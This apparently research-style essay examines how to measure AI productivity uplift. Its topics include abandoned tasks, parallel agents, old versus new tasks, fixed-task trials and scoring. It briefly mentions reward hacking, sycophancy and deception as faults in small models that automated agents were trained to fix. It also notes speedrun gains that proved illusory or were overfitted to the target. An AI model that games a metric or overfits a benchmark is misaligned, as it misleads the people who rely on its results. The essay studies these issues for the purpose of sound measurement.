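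For the invented tasks, this means removing four of the ten AI times. Without the four longest, the AI average is 1.7 hours, 50% below the no-AI average of 3.3. Without the four shortest, it is 4.3 hours, 30% above the no-AI average. The true answer is just inside these bounds, but the range is too wide to be of much use to anyone deciding whether to adopt AI. Farach and colleagues also analysed whether people produced a document at all as a separate outcome, which is close to a composite strategy and needs no trimming.

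Fleming (2025) regrets that many drug trials now use while-on-treatment, hypothetical or principal stratum strategies for their primary endpoints, because these strategies depend on what happens after randomisation. That leaves the treatment policy and composite strategies, and treatment policy can't handle a project that someone drops for good. The composite strategy therefore looks like the best primary measure for a research trial, provided the protocol separates dead ends from other reasons for quitting. The hypothetical speedup is still worth estimating, but as a secondary result with its assumptions stated.

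### When survival analysis can fill the gap

Survival analysis is the usual tool for estimating that hypothetical time, because it uses the hours that people spent on a task even when they never finished it. The most common method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, works through the finishing times in order:

U(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all finishing times tᵢ up to t

U(t) is the estimated share of tasks still unfinished at time t, dᵢ is the number that finish at tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still under way just before tᵢ. A censored task counts toward nᵢ until it drops out. The area under U is the average finishing time.

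Suppose developers in the invented example abandon four of the five long tasks at hour 6. All ten tasks are under way until hour 2, when five finish and U falls from 1 to 1/2. U stays at 1/2 until the last task finishes at hour 10. The average is 2 + 8 × 1/2 = 6 hours, which is correct. The short tasks had all finished by hour 6, so the remaining long task accurately represented the four abandoned ones.

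If developers instead abandon the same four tasks at hour 1, only six are under way at hour 2, and five of them finish, so U falls to 1/6. The average is then 2 + 8 × 1/6 = 3.3 hours, the same wrong figure as before. The method assumes that the abandoned tasks would have finished at the same rate as the six that continued, most of which were short. This case is closer to what happens when someone sees a no-AI assignment and loses interest. Accurate forecasts would again help, because the researchers could analyze long and short tasks separately.

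Forecasts don't fix a worse case, in which people abandon the tasks that would have taken longest. If the four tasks abandoned at hour 6 would have taken 30 hours each, the true average is 14 hours, but the estimate is still 6. The recorded times wouldn't reveal the mistake. Statisticians call this *informative* dropout, because quitting is a sign of how long the task would have taken.

So survival analysis suits tasks that are unfinished for reasons unrelated to how they were going. If a trial closes on 30 June, a task begun on 20 June has less time to finish than one begun in May, regardless of their difficulty. The method doesn't suit tasks that an investigator quits because nothing is working. It also doesn't suit the developer in METR's trial who completed none of their no-AI tasks, because there is no finished work to represent the unfinished tasks.

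Even then, the hours spent before quitting give a lower bound. If each of the four abandoned tasks had already taken 6 hours, the no-AI average must be at least 4.4 hours, and AI must save at least 32% on these tasks. That is much better than 10%, and it requires no assumption about why anyone quit. It does require developers to log their time on work they never finish. (The bound is this simple only because the AI arm finished everything.)

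### Timing work that runs in parallel

An agent can work for an hour or more without help. Some developers told METR that they had trouble reporting how long a task took because they did unrelated work while the agent ran. The task may have a clear endpoint, such as a merge at 12:30, but it is still unclear how many hours it took.

Suppose two tasks would each take a developer 4 hours without AI. With an agent, the developer spends half an hour giving instructions for each task, the agent runs for two hours, and the developer spends another half an hour checking the result. The developer starts instructing one agent at 9:00 and another at 9:30, is free from 10:00 to 11:30, then checks both results and finishes at 12:30.

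| Measure | Without AI | With agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock time for each task | 4 hours | 3 hours | 1.3x |
| Clock time for both tasks | 8 hours | 3.5 hours | 2.3x |
| Active human time for both tasks | 8 hours | 2 hours | 4x |
| Total labour for both tasks, human and agent | 8 hours | 6 hours | 1.3x |

*Clock time* is what matters to someone waiting for the result. But it includes the hour and a half when the developer is free, and if the developer spends that time on a no-AI task from the same trial, those 90 minutes count in both arms. The clock times of the two agent tasks also add up to 6 hours, although the morning lasted only 3.5 hours.

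*Active human time* avoids both problems and is the best main measure of how much a person's work has sped up. But it leaves out the cost of the agents, and it can be very low even when a colleague waits days for an answer.

*Total labour* includes everyone's active time, including reviewers', plus the agents' running time. Adding human hours to agent hours makes little sense unless each is given a price. At $100 for a human hour and $10 for an agent hour, the two tasks cost $800 without AI and $240 with it, a saving of 3.3x, compared with 1.3x when the hours are added without prices. Running time is also easy to inflate. One METR employee uses a technique that feeds an agent the same instructions in a loop, and the agent may keep running after it has stopped doing anything useful.

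Active human time is hard to report from memory, but software can estimate it. METR (2026) tried this on 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff generated in January 2026. The method divides the day into 10-minute windows and counts a window as active if the person typed at least one message in it. A window counts once even if the person was using several sessions. To time a single session, the method splits the window equally among the active sessions, so each of three sessions gets 3.3 minutes. These rules avoid counting the same time more than once, but they miss half an hour spent reading without typing. This omission matters more for research, where an investigator might spend a morning looking at plots.

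An AI judge then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. The ratio of that estimate to the time actually spent ranged from about 1.5x to 13x across the seven people. The person with the highest ratio ran 2.3 main agents at once on average, and the person with the lowest ran 1.05. METR regards these ratios as soft upper bounds on the real gain, partly because people use AI where they expect it to work. The judge's estimates also typically differed from 34 human estimates by a factor of two or three.

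The method handles abandoned work more sensibly than comparing completed tasks does. If someone asks for one thing and then switches to another, the judge gives no credit for the first, but the minutes spent typing messages about it still count, so quitting lowers the ratio. But the judge tended to count work as successful when a person closed a session without complaining, so some abandoned work probably got full credit.

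METR's trials assigned tasks one at a time. Parallel agents were linked to higher ratios, so METR suspected that this design understates what AI can do. It suggests letting people work on several issues at once, or assigning larger issues that suit several agents. In that case, the trial should also assign AI by batch or by day instead of by task. Work in different arms would then never overlap in time, and the researchers could divide the batch's active time by the number of tasks finished without deciding which task each minute belonged to.

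### Which redesigns repair the endpoint

METR listed six directions for future work, mostly to deal with developers who won't work without AI. These directions do much less to clarify when a task counts as finished.

*Observational data* on output per day already accounts for quitting and overlap, because a day spent on abandoned work still counts as a day. Its weakness is the unit of output. Kwa (2026) inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He assumed that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. This approach needs a stable standard for merging even more than a trial does, because it compares work done years apart.

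*Questionnaires* have no endpoint. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much more value they were creating with AI, as distinct from how much faster they were working. That may be the better question, but each person answers it using their own idea of finished work. *Evaluations* of agents working alone do have clear endpoints, because the task's author writes the scoring in advance, but they don't time a person. They also face a separate problem, stated in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

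*Shorter, more intensive experiments*, perhaps with higher pay, should reduce abandonment, since most people can put up with a week without AI. A short trial also cuts off more long tasks when it closes, but that is a smaller problem, because survival analysis can account for a closing date, though not for people who quit because the work is going badly.

*Developer-level experiments*, in which each person uses AI for every task or for none, would fix the timing problem by keeping a developer's parallel work in the same arm. But quitting would be a bigger problem, because the trial would lose all of a developer's tasks when they left, and METR expects more people to refuse to join. These experiments also need many more participants to detect the same effect.

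*Fixed-task experiments* are the only redesign on the list that lets researchers define the endpoint and apply it to everyone. Participants can't withhold a task they didn't choose, though they can still give up on it. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reduced that risk by randomly assigning participants to one of two AI models, so nobody had to work without AI. Without a no-AI group, however, the pilot can't show how much faster people are with AI than without it.

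## Measuring a speedup when AI changes the task

When people choose their own work, AI changes what they choose. An engineer who can write code twice as fast may write more of it, and a researcher may add experiments that would have been too slow to run by hand. The measured speedup therefore depends on whether it is based on the tasks people would have done without AI or the tasks they do with it. In May 2026, METR published a short model of this problem that separates three quantities people often treat as a single measure of productivity.

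### Old tasks, new tasks and value

*Old tasks* are the work someone would do on a typical day if AI were not available. *New tasks* are the work the same person does when AI is available, including anything they still do by hand. Uplift on either set is the speedup on those tasks, written as a percentage gain, so a 1.33x speedup is a 33% uplift. *Uplift in value* is the value of what the person produces with AI divided by the value of what they would produce without it in the same number of hours.

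METR gives the example of an engineer who works eight hours a day. Writing a document takes an hour with or without AI, while a pull request takes an hour without AI and half an hour with it. The engineer spends half the day on each type of task, producing four documents and four pull requests without AI, or four documents and eight pull requests with it.

The old tasks take 8 hours without AI and 6 with it, an uplift of 33%. The new tasks take 8 hours with AI and would take 12 without it, an uplift of 50%. The uplift in value depends on what the four extra pull requests are worth. METR supposes that value is √(documents × pull requests), so extra work of one kind adds less value if the other kind doesn't also increase. Value then rises from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 41%.

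In a more extreme version, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The engineer's daily output rises from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request to four of each, and the differences between the three measures become much larger.

| Measure | Pull requests 2x as fast | Pull requests 5x as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift on old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Uplift in value | 41% | 124% |
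| Uplift on new tasks | 50% | 200% |

### Why value falls in between

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) give the mathematics behind METR's note. A worker has T hours and picks the mix of tasks that produces the most value. That value is V₀ without AI and V₁ with it, and U(old) and U(new) are the uplifts on old and new tasks, as ratios.

With AI, the old tasks take only T/U(old) hours. The worker could fill the rest of the time by doing U(old) times as much of every old task, which would be worth U(old) × V₀. They choose the new mix instead, so it must be worth at least that much:

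V₁ ≥ U(old) × V₀

Without AI, the new tasks would take U(new) × T hours. In T hours the worker could do only a fraction 1/U(new) of each, worth V₁/U(new). Before AI they could have chosen this and didn't, so the old mix must have been worth at least as much:

V₀ ≥ V₁ / U(new)

Putting the two together gives

U(old) ≤ V₁/V₀ ≤ U(new).

Economists use the same argument to measure the cost of living. If coffee gets cheaper and people buy more of it, multiplying the price drop by the amount they used to buy understates their gain, while multiplying it by the amount they buy now overstates it.

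The proof assumes that value scales with the amount of work, so that doing a third more of everything is worth a third more. Research often violates this assumption, because a team that needs one answer gains little from a second copy of it. Cunningham and Whitfill also offer a definition that suits such cases better, the ratio of the hours needed without AI to the hours needed with it to reach the same level of value. This ratio is at least the uplift on old tasks when measured at the level the worker reached before AI, and at most the uplift on new tasks when measured at the level they reach now. But the ratio may differ between the two levels, so a single figure for the uplift in value need not lie between the uplifts on old and new tasks.

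The proof also assumes that workers know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial were wrong even about the direction of the effect. Suppose the engineer believes that AI halves the time for a pull request, when it actually raises it from 60 minutes to 75. They therefore spend more of the day on code and finish with 2 documents and 4.8 pull requests. Uplift is 0.89x on the old tasks and 0.85x on the new ones. Uplift in value, by METR's square-root formula, is 0.77x, which is below both. METR lists other reasons the order can fail. Someone may use AI today to learn it, even though it slows them down, few employers reward exactly what they value, and there is no standard way to divide a day into tasks.

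### Cadillac tasks

METR calls a job a *Cadillac task* when someone does it only because AI has made it quick, and its value is much lower than the time saved would suggest. The term comes from Cunningham (2026), *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, which compares AI to a price cut that makes a Cadillac as cheap as a Toyota, rather than one that makes all cars cheaper. A Toyota buyer who switches gets a car with a much higher list price, but they had never thought the difference worth paying.

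Such tasks can inflate uplift on new tasks without limit. If a job would take 200 hours by hand and takes one hour with AI, its speedup is 200x, though it may be worth barely more than an hour of ordinary work. One of *Formal Uplift*'s two authors began building personal apps once an AI model could produce a working one on the first attempt. He hadn't built them when earlier tools made them easier to build, which is good evidence that they weren't worth much to him.

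Kwa gives examples from METR's own research staff, including someone who redid a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check. He also sets a minimum, though a low one, on the value of such work. Most of his colleagues get less than a 25x speedup on it, so a task that would have taken an hour by hand still takes them at least 1/25 of an hour. If they spend their time sensibly, that task must be worth at least 1/25 as much as an hour of their usual coding.

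Work that people do only because they have AI seems to be common. In August 2025, 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic estimated that it made up 27% of their work with Claude (Anthropic, 2025). One METR staff member put 3.5 of 8 pull requests in this category, and METR calculated that these accounted for about 47% of the time all eight would have taken that person without AI. Some of this work is merely nice to have, such as the dashboards Anthropic's staff mentioned, but they also listed tests, documentation and exploratory research. An exploratory experiment that was impractical without AI may be the most valuable work a researcher does that month.

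Epoch AI asked AI judges to estimate how long the code that 41 core contributors merged into OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken without AI. By these estimates, 8% of contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026 held more than 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. Nobody could have done that much in a day by hand, so these hours can't be time that AI saved on the contributors' old workload, which is a sign of how much their tasks have changed. Epoch AI treats its estimates only as an upper bound on time saved.

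A single calculation can easily mix old and new tasks. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. They took the share of work that Claude is used for, about 11%, from a list of pre-AI occupations, but the time saved, 80%, from conversations that people chose to have with Claude. Claude may make translating one paragraph five times as fast without speeding up the rest of a translator's old work as much.

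### One model or five

The same problem arises within a single research task. Suppose a researcher plans to explain a behaviour in one language model, a task that would take 20 hours without AI. With AI, they have the explanation after 8 hours. Repeating the analysis on other models now looks quick, so they extend the study to five models and stop after a total of 24 hours.

| What the trial times | Without AI | With AI | Speedup |
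|---|---|---|---|
| Work until the final stop | 20 hours | 24 hours | 0.8x |
| Base deliverable, one model | 20 hours | 8 hours | 2.5x |
| Enlarged study, five models | 100 hours (estimated) | 24 hours | 4.2x |

The 0.8x figure is useful for scheduling because it reflects how soon the researcher is free for something else. It also matches the experience of a colleague who sees nothing until the whole study is finished. It doesn't show that AI slowed the work down, because the 24 hours produced a different result.

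The 2.5x figure is the uplift on old tasks, meaning how much sooner the planned answer arrived. A trial that set out to measure the speed of planned research should report this figure first, since both arms reach the same endpoint. The figure excludes any value from the other four models.

The 4.2x is the uplift on new tasks, or how many times longer the enlarged study would have taken without AI. It is the least secure of the three figures because nobody did that study without AI. The 100-hour estimate assumes that each model would take another 20 hours, but a researcher could probably reuse much of the code and many of the prompts. If each extra model took 10 hours by hand, the total would be 60 hours and the speedup 2.5x. To measure the speedup properly, a trial would have to assign some people to do the five-model study without AI. Few are likely to volunteer, given how many developers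 refused to work without AI in METR's late-2025 trial.

None of these figures is the uplift in value, but they help to estimate it. In 24 hours with AI, the researcher could have finished three one-model studies instead. Extending the first study was therefore a good use of time only if the five-model study is worth at least three one-model studies. If it is worth exactly three, the uplift in value is 3 × 20/24, or 2.5x. If the four extra models together add only half as much value as the first, the study is worth 1.5 one-model studies and the uplift in value is 1.25x, half the uplift on old tasks. Extending the study would then have been a mistake, but an easy one to make, because each extra model takes only four hours.

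METR's trials probably measured something between the old-task and new-task figures. Developers listed their tasks knowing that they might have AI for each one, so the lists differed both from what they would have done without AI and from what they would have done with AI guaranteed. The difference was probably small in early 2025, when METR saw little sign that AI was changing which tasks people took on.

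### Rules for a change of scope

A scope change is an intercurrent event, but it usually changes what a measurement means rather than preventing the measurement. The five-model study still has a finishing time, but it is for a different task from the one the trial assigned. A protocol can handle this by keeping the original task fixed and recording every departure from it.

The researcher should write down the base deliverable before random assignment, in enough detail for a stranger to tell whether it has been produced. "Show whether altering one internal pattern stops this model refusing dosage questions, on 50 prompts not used to find the pattern" is specific enough, while "Investigate the refusals" is too vague. Cunningham suggests asking people to list their tasks and mark which they would do with AI and which without. A trial could ask the same about the parts of each project. The parts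 the researcher would do either way make a good base deliverable, and the rest are a forecast of how the scope might grow.

Once work begins, the researcher dates every amendment and notes what changed and why. The dates matter because an extra model may be part of a better plan if it was added on the first morning, but may be a search for a more favorable answer if it was added after a disappointing result. The researcher also logs removals, since someone who drops the 50-prompt test to finish sooner has not produced the base deliverable.

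Trials should time the base and the extension separately, and the researcher should save a copy of the work as soon as the base is ready. Separate timing is difficult because someone with several agents may start all five models at once. Requiring them to finish the first model before starting the others would separate the times clearly but might rule out the most efficient way of using AI. A less restrictive rule is to have researchers submit the base deliverable whenever it is ready, while the other analyses continue, and to count the time spent on any shared work toward the base. This tends to understate the speedup, since code that handles five models usually takes longer to write than code for one.

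Finally, a blinded judge decides whether each addition was necessary or optional. An addition is necessary if the base deliverable would fail its written standard without it, and time spent on necessary additions counts towards the base. Suppose 3 of the 16 extra hours in the example were spent checking that a faulty measuring tool hadn't produced the apparent pattern. If the judge rules the check necessary, the base took 11 hours and the speedup falls from 2.5x to 1.8x. But the same standard must then apply to the work done without AI. A researcher who stopped at 20 hours without ruling out a faulty tool hadn't finished, so comparing 20 hours with 11 would penalise the AI arm for being more careful.

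The judge should see each amendment and the reason for it, but not the hours spent or the name of any tool. Even so, an amendment such as adding four models in an afternoon will sometimes reveal the trial arm. Counting lines of code avoids that problem but can't replace the judge, because AI may write more lines to do the same work.

### When the original question was wrong

These rules assume that the base deliverable still makes sense at the end. Suppose an investigator sets out to find the internal pattern that makes a model refuse dosage questions. At hour 3, an AI agent's search of the logs suggests that a separate filter is blocking the questions before they reach the model. If so, the pattern doesn't exist, and nobody can produce the base deliverable.

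Recording this as 3 hours against 20 would give a speedup of 6.7x, which could be badly wrong. Without AI, the investigator might have noticed the filter at hour 5. Or they might have submitted a plausible account of an irrelevant pattern at hour 20, in which case the comparison would be between a correct result and a wrong one. The agent could also be mistaken, and the filter might explain only a third of the refusals.

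Much of the difficulty disappears if the protocol defines the base deliverable by the decision it serves. If the team wants to know what to change so that the model answers dosage questions, then "turn off the filter" is an answer to the original question, and the scope has not changed. The investigator can test that answer by turning the filter off and seeing whether the refusals stop.

Some questions have no such decision behind them. For these, the protocol can let a task end when the researcher shows that its premise is false, provided that a blinded judge requires as much evidence as for a positive answer. The trial should then report how many tasks ended this way in each arm. Any replacement question is a new task and is timed separately. If a researcher drops a question only because another is more interesting, the task counts as abandoned, because the original question still has an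 answer.

The judge also needs to check whether the question's premise holds for every answer, including those from researchers who didn't doubt it. Otherwise an answer that relies on a false premise counts as an ordinary success, and the arm whose researchers notice fewer mistakes can look more productive. If several people work on the same question and one of them refutes its premise, the judge has reason to recheck the others' answers. If only one person works on each question, the judge can have an independent researcher check a random sample of answers from both arms.

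Even then, the time saved may be a poor measure of the benefit. Finding the filter might save the team 17 hours, or it might prevent months of work on the wrong part of the system.

### Asking about value instead of speed

METR surveyed 349 technical workers and worded its question about value in three ways. In one version, it asked how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. This is close to Cunningham and Whitfill's definition, which is based on the hours needed to reach the same value. In another, it asked how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. In the third, it asked what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. METR asked about speed separately.

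The median answer for speed was 3x, while the medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4x to 2x. The model predicts this order if people answer the speed question with their new tasks in mind. METR gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't help with the rest of the week's work, the speedup is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x, although the website may hardly matter to the research. METR had expected more cases like this, and so a wider gap between speed and value. The gap may have been narrower because people tend to think in terms of speed even when asked about value.

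The value figures are not very reliable. Someone who would have produced half as much value without AI should need two months without it to match one month's work with it, but answers to the questions about value produced and time needed were noticeably inconsistent. METR looked closely at the seven people who reported at least 10x on two or more value questions. It could examine public output from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the change. METR's staff gave lower answers than any other group, perhaps because they knew how far developers had misjudged AI's effect in the early trial. The sample was also far from random, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

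The distinction matters for claims by AI companies. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes Anthropic for reporting a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model without explaining what it meant. The post gives two possible meanings. One is how much slower the company would have been at last week's work without AI, which is close to uplift on new tasks. The other is how much faster employees would have to work without AI for the company to be equally well off, which is close to value. The post's low-confidence guess for the second was about 1.55x. Both numbers could be right, because employees who took on many Cadillac tasks would report a large gain on the first measure and a modest one on the second.

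METR recommends that companies ask managers or productivity researchers the value question, since they are closer to deciding whether AI is worth its cost. A research trial could similarly ask the people who will use the five-model study whether they would have preferred three single-model studies.

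## A fixed research task scored against the clock

A trial can largely prevent changes of scope by giving everyone the same task and scoring it the same way. METR published a pilot of this design on 30 November 2026. Participants had to shorten the runtime of a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing AI model further on new data. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active human time.

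People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup. METR released the result as a research note, which gets less review than its full research posts.

Speeding up a training script, like most research, has no natural last step, but a computer can time the script after every change, so researchers can see how good the work was at any point. A time limit alone can't show how much AI speeds up the work, but with this record researchers can compare how long participants took to reach the same result with and without AI. The trial must also specify what the script still has to produce, because otherwise participants could make it faster by skipping the training.

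### From a score curve to a speedup

For each participant, researchers record the best runtime so far throughout the session. They then choose a reference score *s* and find the time T(s) at which each arm first reaches it. The speedup at that reference is

S(s) = T(s, older model) / T(s, newer model).

Suppose a script takes 60 minutes to run at the start of a trial, and the two arms improve it as follows (the numbers are invented).

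| Reference runtime | Older model | Newer model | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1x |
| 30 minutes | 4 hours | 2.5 hours | 1.6x |
| 25 minutes | 8 hours | 4 hours | 2x |
| 20 minutes | Not within 8 hours | 7 hours | More than 1.1x |

The newer model makes no difference at first, perhaps because both models suggest the same standard fixes. Its advantage appears once those fixes run out. In the last row, 8/7 is only a lower bound, so the true speedup could be the largest in the table.

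Easy gains do run out in this kind of work. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on the same eight chips. Contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR (2026) estimated that each 1% gain took little more than an hour of work in the early months, when contestants were mostly applying known techniques, and about 16 hours later. A trial with an unoptimised script and an easy reference would therefore mostly measure how quickly people apply known techniques.

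METR's pilot used the older model's eight-hour performance as the reference. This is sensible because it uses the whole session and both arms reach it. But it sets the older arm's time at eight hours, even if that arm stopped improving earlier. If the Opus 4.6 group had reached its final score at hour 5, the speedup would have been 5/4.4, or 1.1x. This is less of a risk with a group average, since someone is usually still making progress.

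The reference is also an estimate, and a small error in it can noticeably change the measured speedup. In the invented trial, the older arm might by chance have finished at 24 minutes instead of 25. The newer arm would then have needed about 4.6 hours to match it, and the speedup would have been 1.7x. If the older arm had finished at 26 minutes, the speedup would have been 2.2x. The flatter the newer arm's curve is around the reference, the more such errors affect the result.

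The length of the session can also change which agent ranks first. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran AI agents on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the best claimed record was 2,600. After 24 hours, an agent running GPT-5.5 was at 3,234 steps, just ahead of a rival at 3,240. But by day 3.7 the rival had closed 28% of the gap to the record, while GPT-5.5's best result closed only 8%.

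### Runs that never reach the reference

One model in Prime Intellect's ranking, GLM 5.3, has no record. Any trial with a demanding reference will probably have some runs like this, and the measured speedup depends on how the researchers treat them.

Suppose five people in each arm aim for 25 minutes. With the newer model, they reach that target after 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 hours. With the older one, three people reach it after 3, 4 and 6 hours, and two are still short when the session ends at hour 8. If those two are left out, the average is 4.3 hours with the older model and 4.2 with the newer one, so the models look almost equal. If they are counted as 8 hours, the older model's average rises to 5.8 hours, or 1.4 times the newer model's. That ratio is a lower bound, because both people would have needed more than 8 hours.

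The median time to reach the reference is 6 hours with the older model and 4 with the newer one, a speedup of 1.5x. Using the median avoids guessing how much longer the people who didn't reach the reference would have taken, and it works as long as more than half of each arm reaches it. The researchers should still report that five out of five people reached the reference in one arm and three out of five in the other, since a team with one investigator and one deadline may care more about those counts than about the speedup.

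Averaging the scores before looking for the crossing point can hide such failures. If one person has cut the script's running time to 15 minutes at hour 2 while another is stuck at 33, their average is 24. The average has then crossed the 25-minute threshold by hour 2, although the second person may never reach it.

### When luck improves the best score

The same script takes slightly different times on different runs, so a score that keeps only the best time so far favors lucky measurements. If repeated timings of an unchanged script have a standard deviation of 1%, the best of 10 will look about 1.5% faster than the true average, and the best of 100 about 2.5% faster. A model that helps people test more versions could therefore appear to speed up their work even if none of the versions is any better.

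METR saw this when it let AI agents work alone on the speedrun, spending up to $10,000 over five days on a single run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but when METR re-tested their final programs, it found no gain over the starting point. For its main results, METR re-ran every solution reported as progress at least 40 times. A trial with human participants can do the same by saving each version, timing it again after the session, and drawing the curve from the new measurements.

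Some real speed gains come from changes a maintainer would not merge. The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70% of the ideas from the two best models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, would be mergeable, but those ideas accounted for only about 60% of the speed gain from Opus 4.8 and 50% from GPT-5.5. The maintainer rejected some of the rest as too closely fitted to the exact target. If one arm of a trial produced more of these changes than the other, that arm would look better on a curve based on runtime alone. Asking a maintainer to review the saved versions would fix this, but would bring back a human gatekeeper.

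### Counting ideas that fail

METR based its figure of 16 hours per 1% gain on interviews and an AI judge. Two prolific contributors estimated that six of their records, which together cut training time by 9.8%, had taken about 140 hours, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. The AI judge estimated the work behind every record from the code and discussion, which came to about 10 hours per 1%. Its estimates for the six records were more than a third below the contributors' own, and correcting for that gives 16 hours.

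Most of the time went into ideas that failed. One contributor remembered tinkering for about 20 hours before seeing any sign of the improvement that led to a record. Once an idea worked, the remaining work was usually quick, and one late record took only ten minutes. The finished code shows little of this effort. For one small change, the judge estimated 7 hours, but the contributor who made it reported 40, much of it spent reading and experimenting. In an earlier analysis of the contest, METR (2026) called this survivorship bias, since the public record directly shows only ideas that worked.

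A trial that times only the successful idea can badly overstate the speedup. Suppose an idea takes four hours to test without AI and one in four works, so each success takes 16 hours on average. With AI, a test takes one hour, but people try weaker ideas and only one in ten works, so each success takes 10 hours. AI speeds up testing the successful idea by 4x, but the research as a whole by only 1.6x. The second figure is the right one, because nobody could have picked out the successful idea in advance. A fixed task scored against the clock captures it automatically, because time spent on failed ideas counts too.

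The clock doesn't count thinking done before the session. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours over the year on background thinking and conversations, or 28 hours for each of his 18 records. METR left this time out of its estimate, though it exceeds the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported for the six records. In a randomised trial, people with a lot of background knowledge should be spread across both arms, so the speedup is still a fair comparison. But work completed in eight hours in such a trial may depend on many more hours spent beforehand.

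Failed ideas can also be useful to other people. Someone who spends eight hours ruling out five plausible approaches leaves the script no faster, but a colleague can skip all five. Participants could log each idea, how long it took and why they dropped it, and a blinded judge could decide which failures were informative. Researchers should report the informative failures separately and not add them to the score, because AI makes failures easy to produce. GPT-5.5 generated about 650 variants in its speedrun attempt, mostly by adjusting the same few settings.

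### Estimating the missing no-AI time

METR's pilot had no arm working without AI, so its 1.8x is Fable 5's speedup over Opus 4.6. Fable 5's speedup over no AI would be 1.8 times the speedup that Opus 4.6 gives over no AI on the same task. If Opus 4.6 makes people twice as fast, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slows them down as much as the tools of early 2025 did, Fable 5 makes them only 1.5 times as fast.

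Researchers could run a series of such comparisons, testing each new model against the previous one. Each comparison would need similar participants, the same task and the same reference score. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes standardised task libraries and versioned evaluation infrastructure as emerging solutions to the problems of uplift trials, and both would help here. But good models may eventually reach an old reference score in minutes, and a task that becomes public may end up in their training data. METR found such contamination when it started agents from an old speedrun record.

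Another option is to estimate how long the work would take without AI. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests timing people with each new model on about 50 tasks whose no-AI times have been estimated. One example is writing a basic JavaScript interpreter, which might have taken a programmer 80 hours in 2022. If the tasks take an hour each on average with AI, testing each model would cost roughly $10,000.

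That takes little effort, but the result depends on the accuracy of the estimates. METR's speedrun study shows how sensitive a result can be to them. It calculated an *expenditure horizon* for each AI agent, the budget at which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. Assuming a 1% gain takes $2,500 of human labour, the horizon for Opus 4.8 is $3,300. It falls to $120 at $1,000 per 1% and rises to $14,400 at $10,000, so a tenfold change in the assumed cost of human work changes the horizon 120-fold. Ratios of working times are less sensitive, since doubling the no-AI estimate only doubles the speedup.

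Even measuring no-AI times directly has become harder. *Cyborg evals* argues that engineers who depend on AI are now slower without it than engineers used to be, and gives the example of a task that took 8 hours in 2024 and now takes 20. A trial using today's no-AI times would make AI look 2.5 times as helpful on that task as one using 2024 times. Today's times are the right baseline for an employer deciding whether to cancel its AI subscriptions, while the 2024 times are right for measuring how much AI has accelerated research since then.

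### Alignment research with a score

Making a script faster is unusually easy to score as research. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended, is usually much harder to score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) turned part of it into a scored task in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic paper from August. They built agents from Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). An agent proposes a training method, trains the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and submits it to a separate evaluator. Five agents work in parallel on each fault and can read one another's results. They stop after 48 hours or when their scores level off.

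Three to five benchmarks measure each fault. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A method's result on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1. The overall result is the geometric mean of these shares, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that fails to improve on one benchmark scores zero overall, and the evaluator disqualifies any method that significantly damages the model's general abilities.

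The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For each fault, the best method also improved on the untrained model on another benchmark, which the agents never saw. This is good evidence that the agents hadn't merely fitted their methods to the tests, and a trial of AI assistance could use a hidden benchmark to check for the same problem.

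Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced alignment researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The score of the best human idea for each fault served as the reference, which the agents passed after 6.4 hours on average (confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9). This isn't a speedup, though the comparison resembles the one in METR's pilot. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. The clock also started only at the agents' first idea, after a literature review, and five agents working for 6.4 hours amounts to 32 agent-hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison either.

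For two faults, every human idea scored zero, so the agents only had to produce a valid method that scored above zero. For reward hacking, their first idea did this, and the recorded time was 0.0 hours. On the four faults where a human idea passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, the agents took 8.6 hours on average. A reference score that nobody in one arm has reached is weak evidence of relative speed, and here it made the agents look faster.

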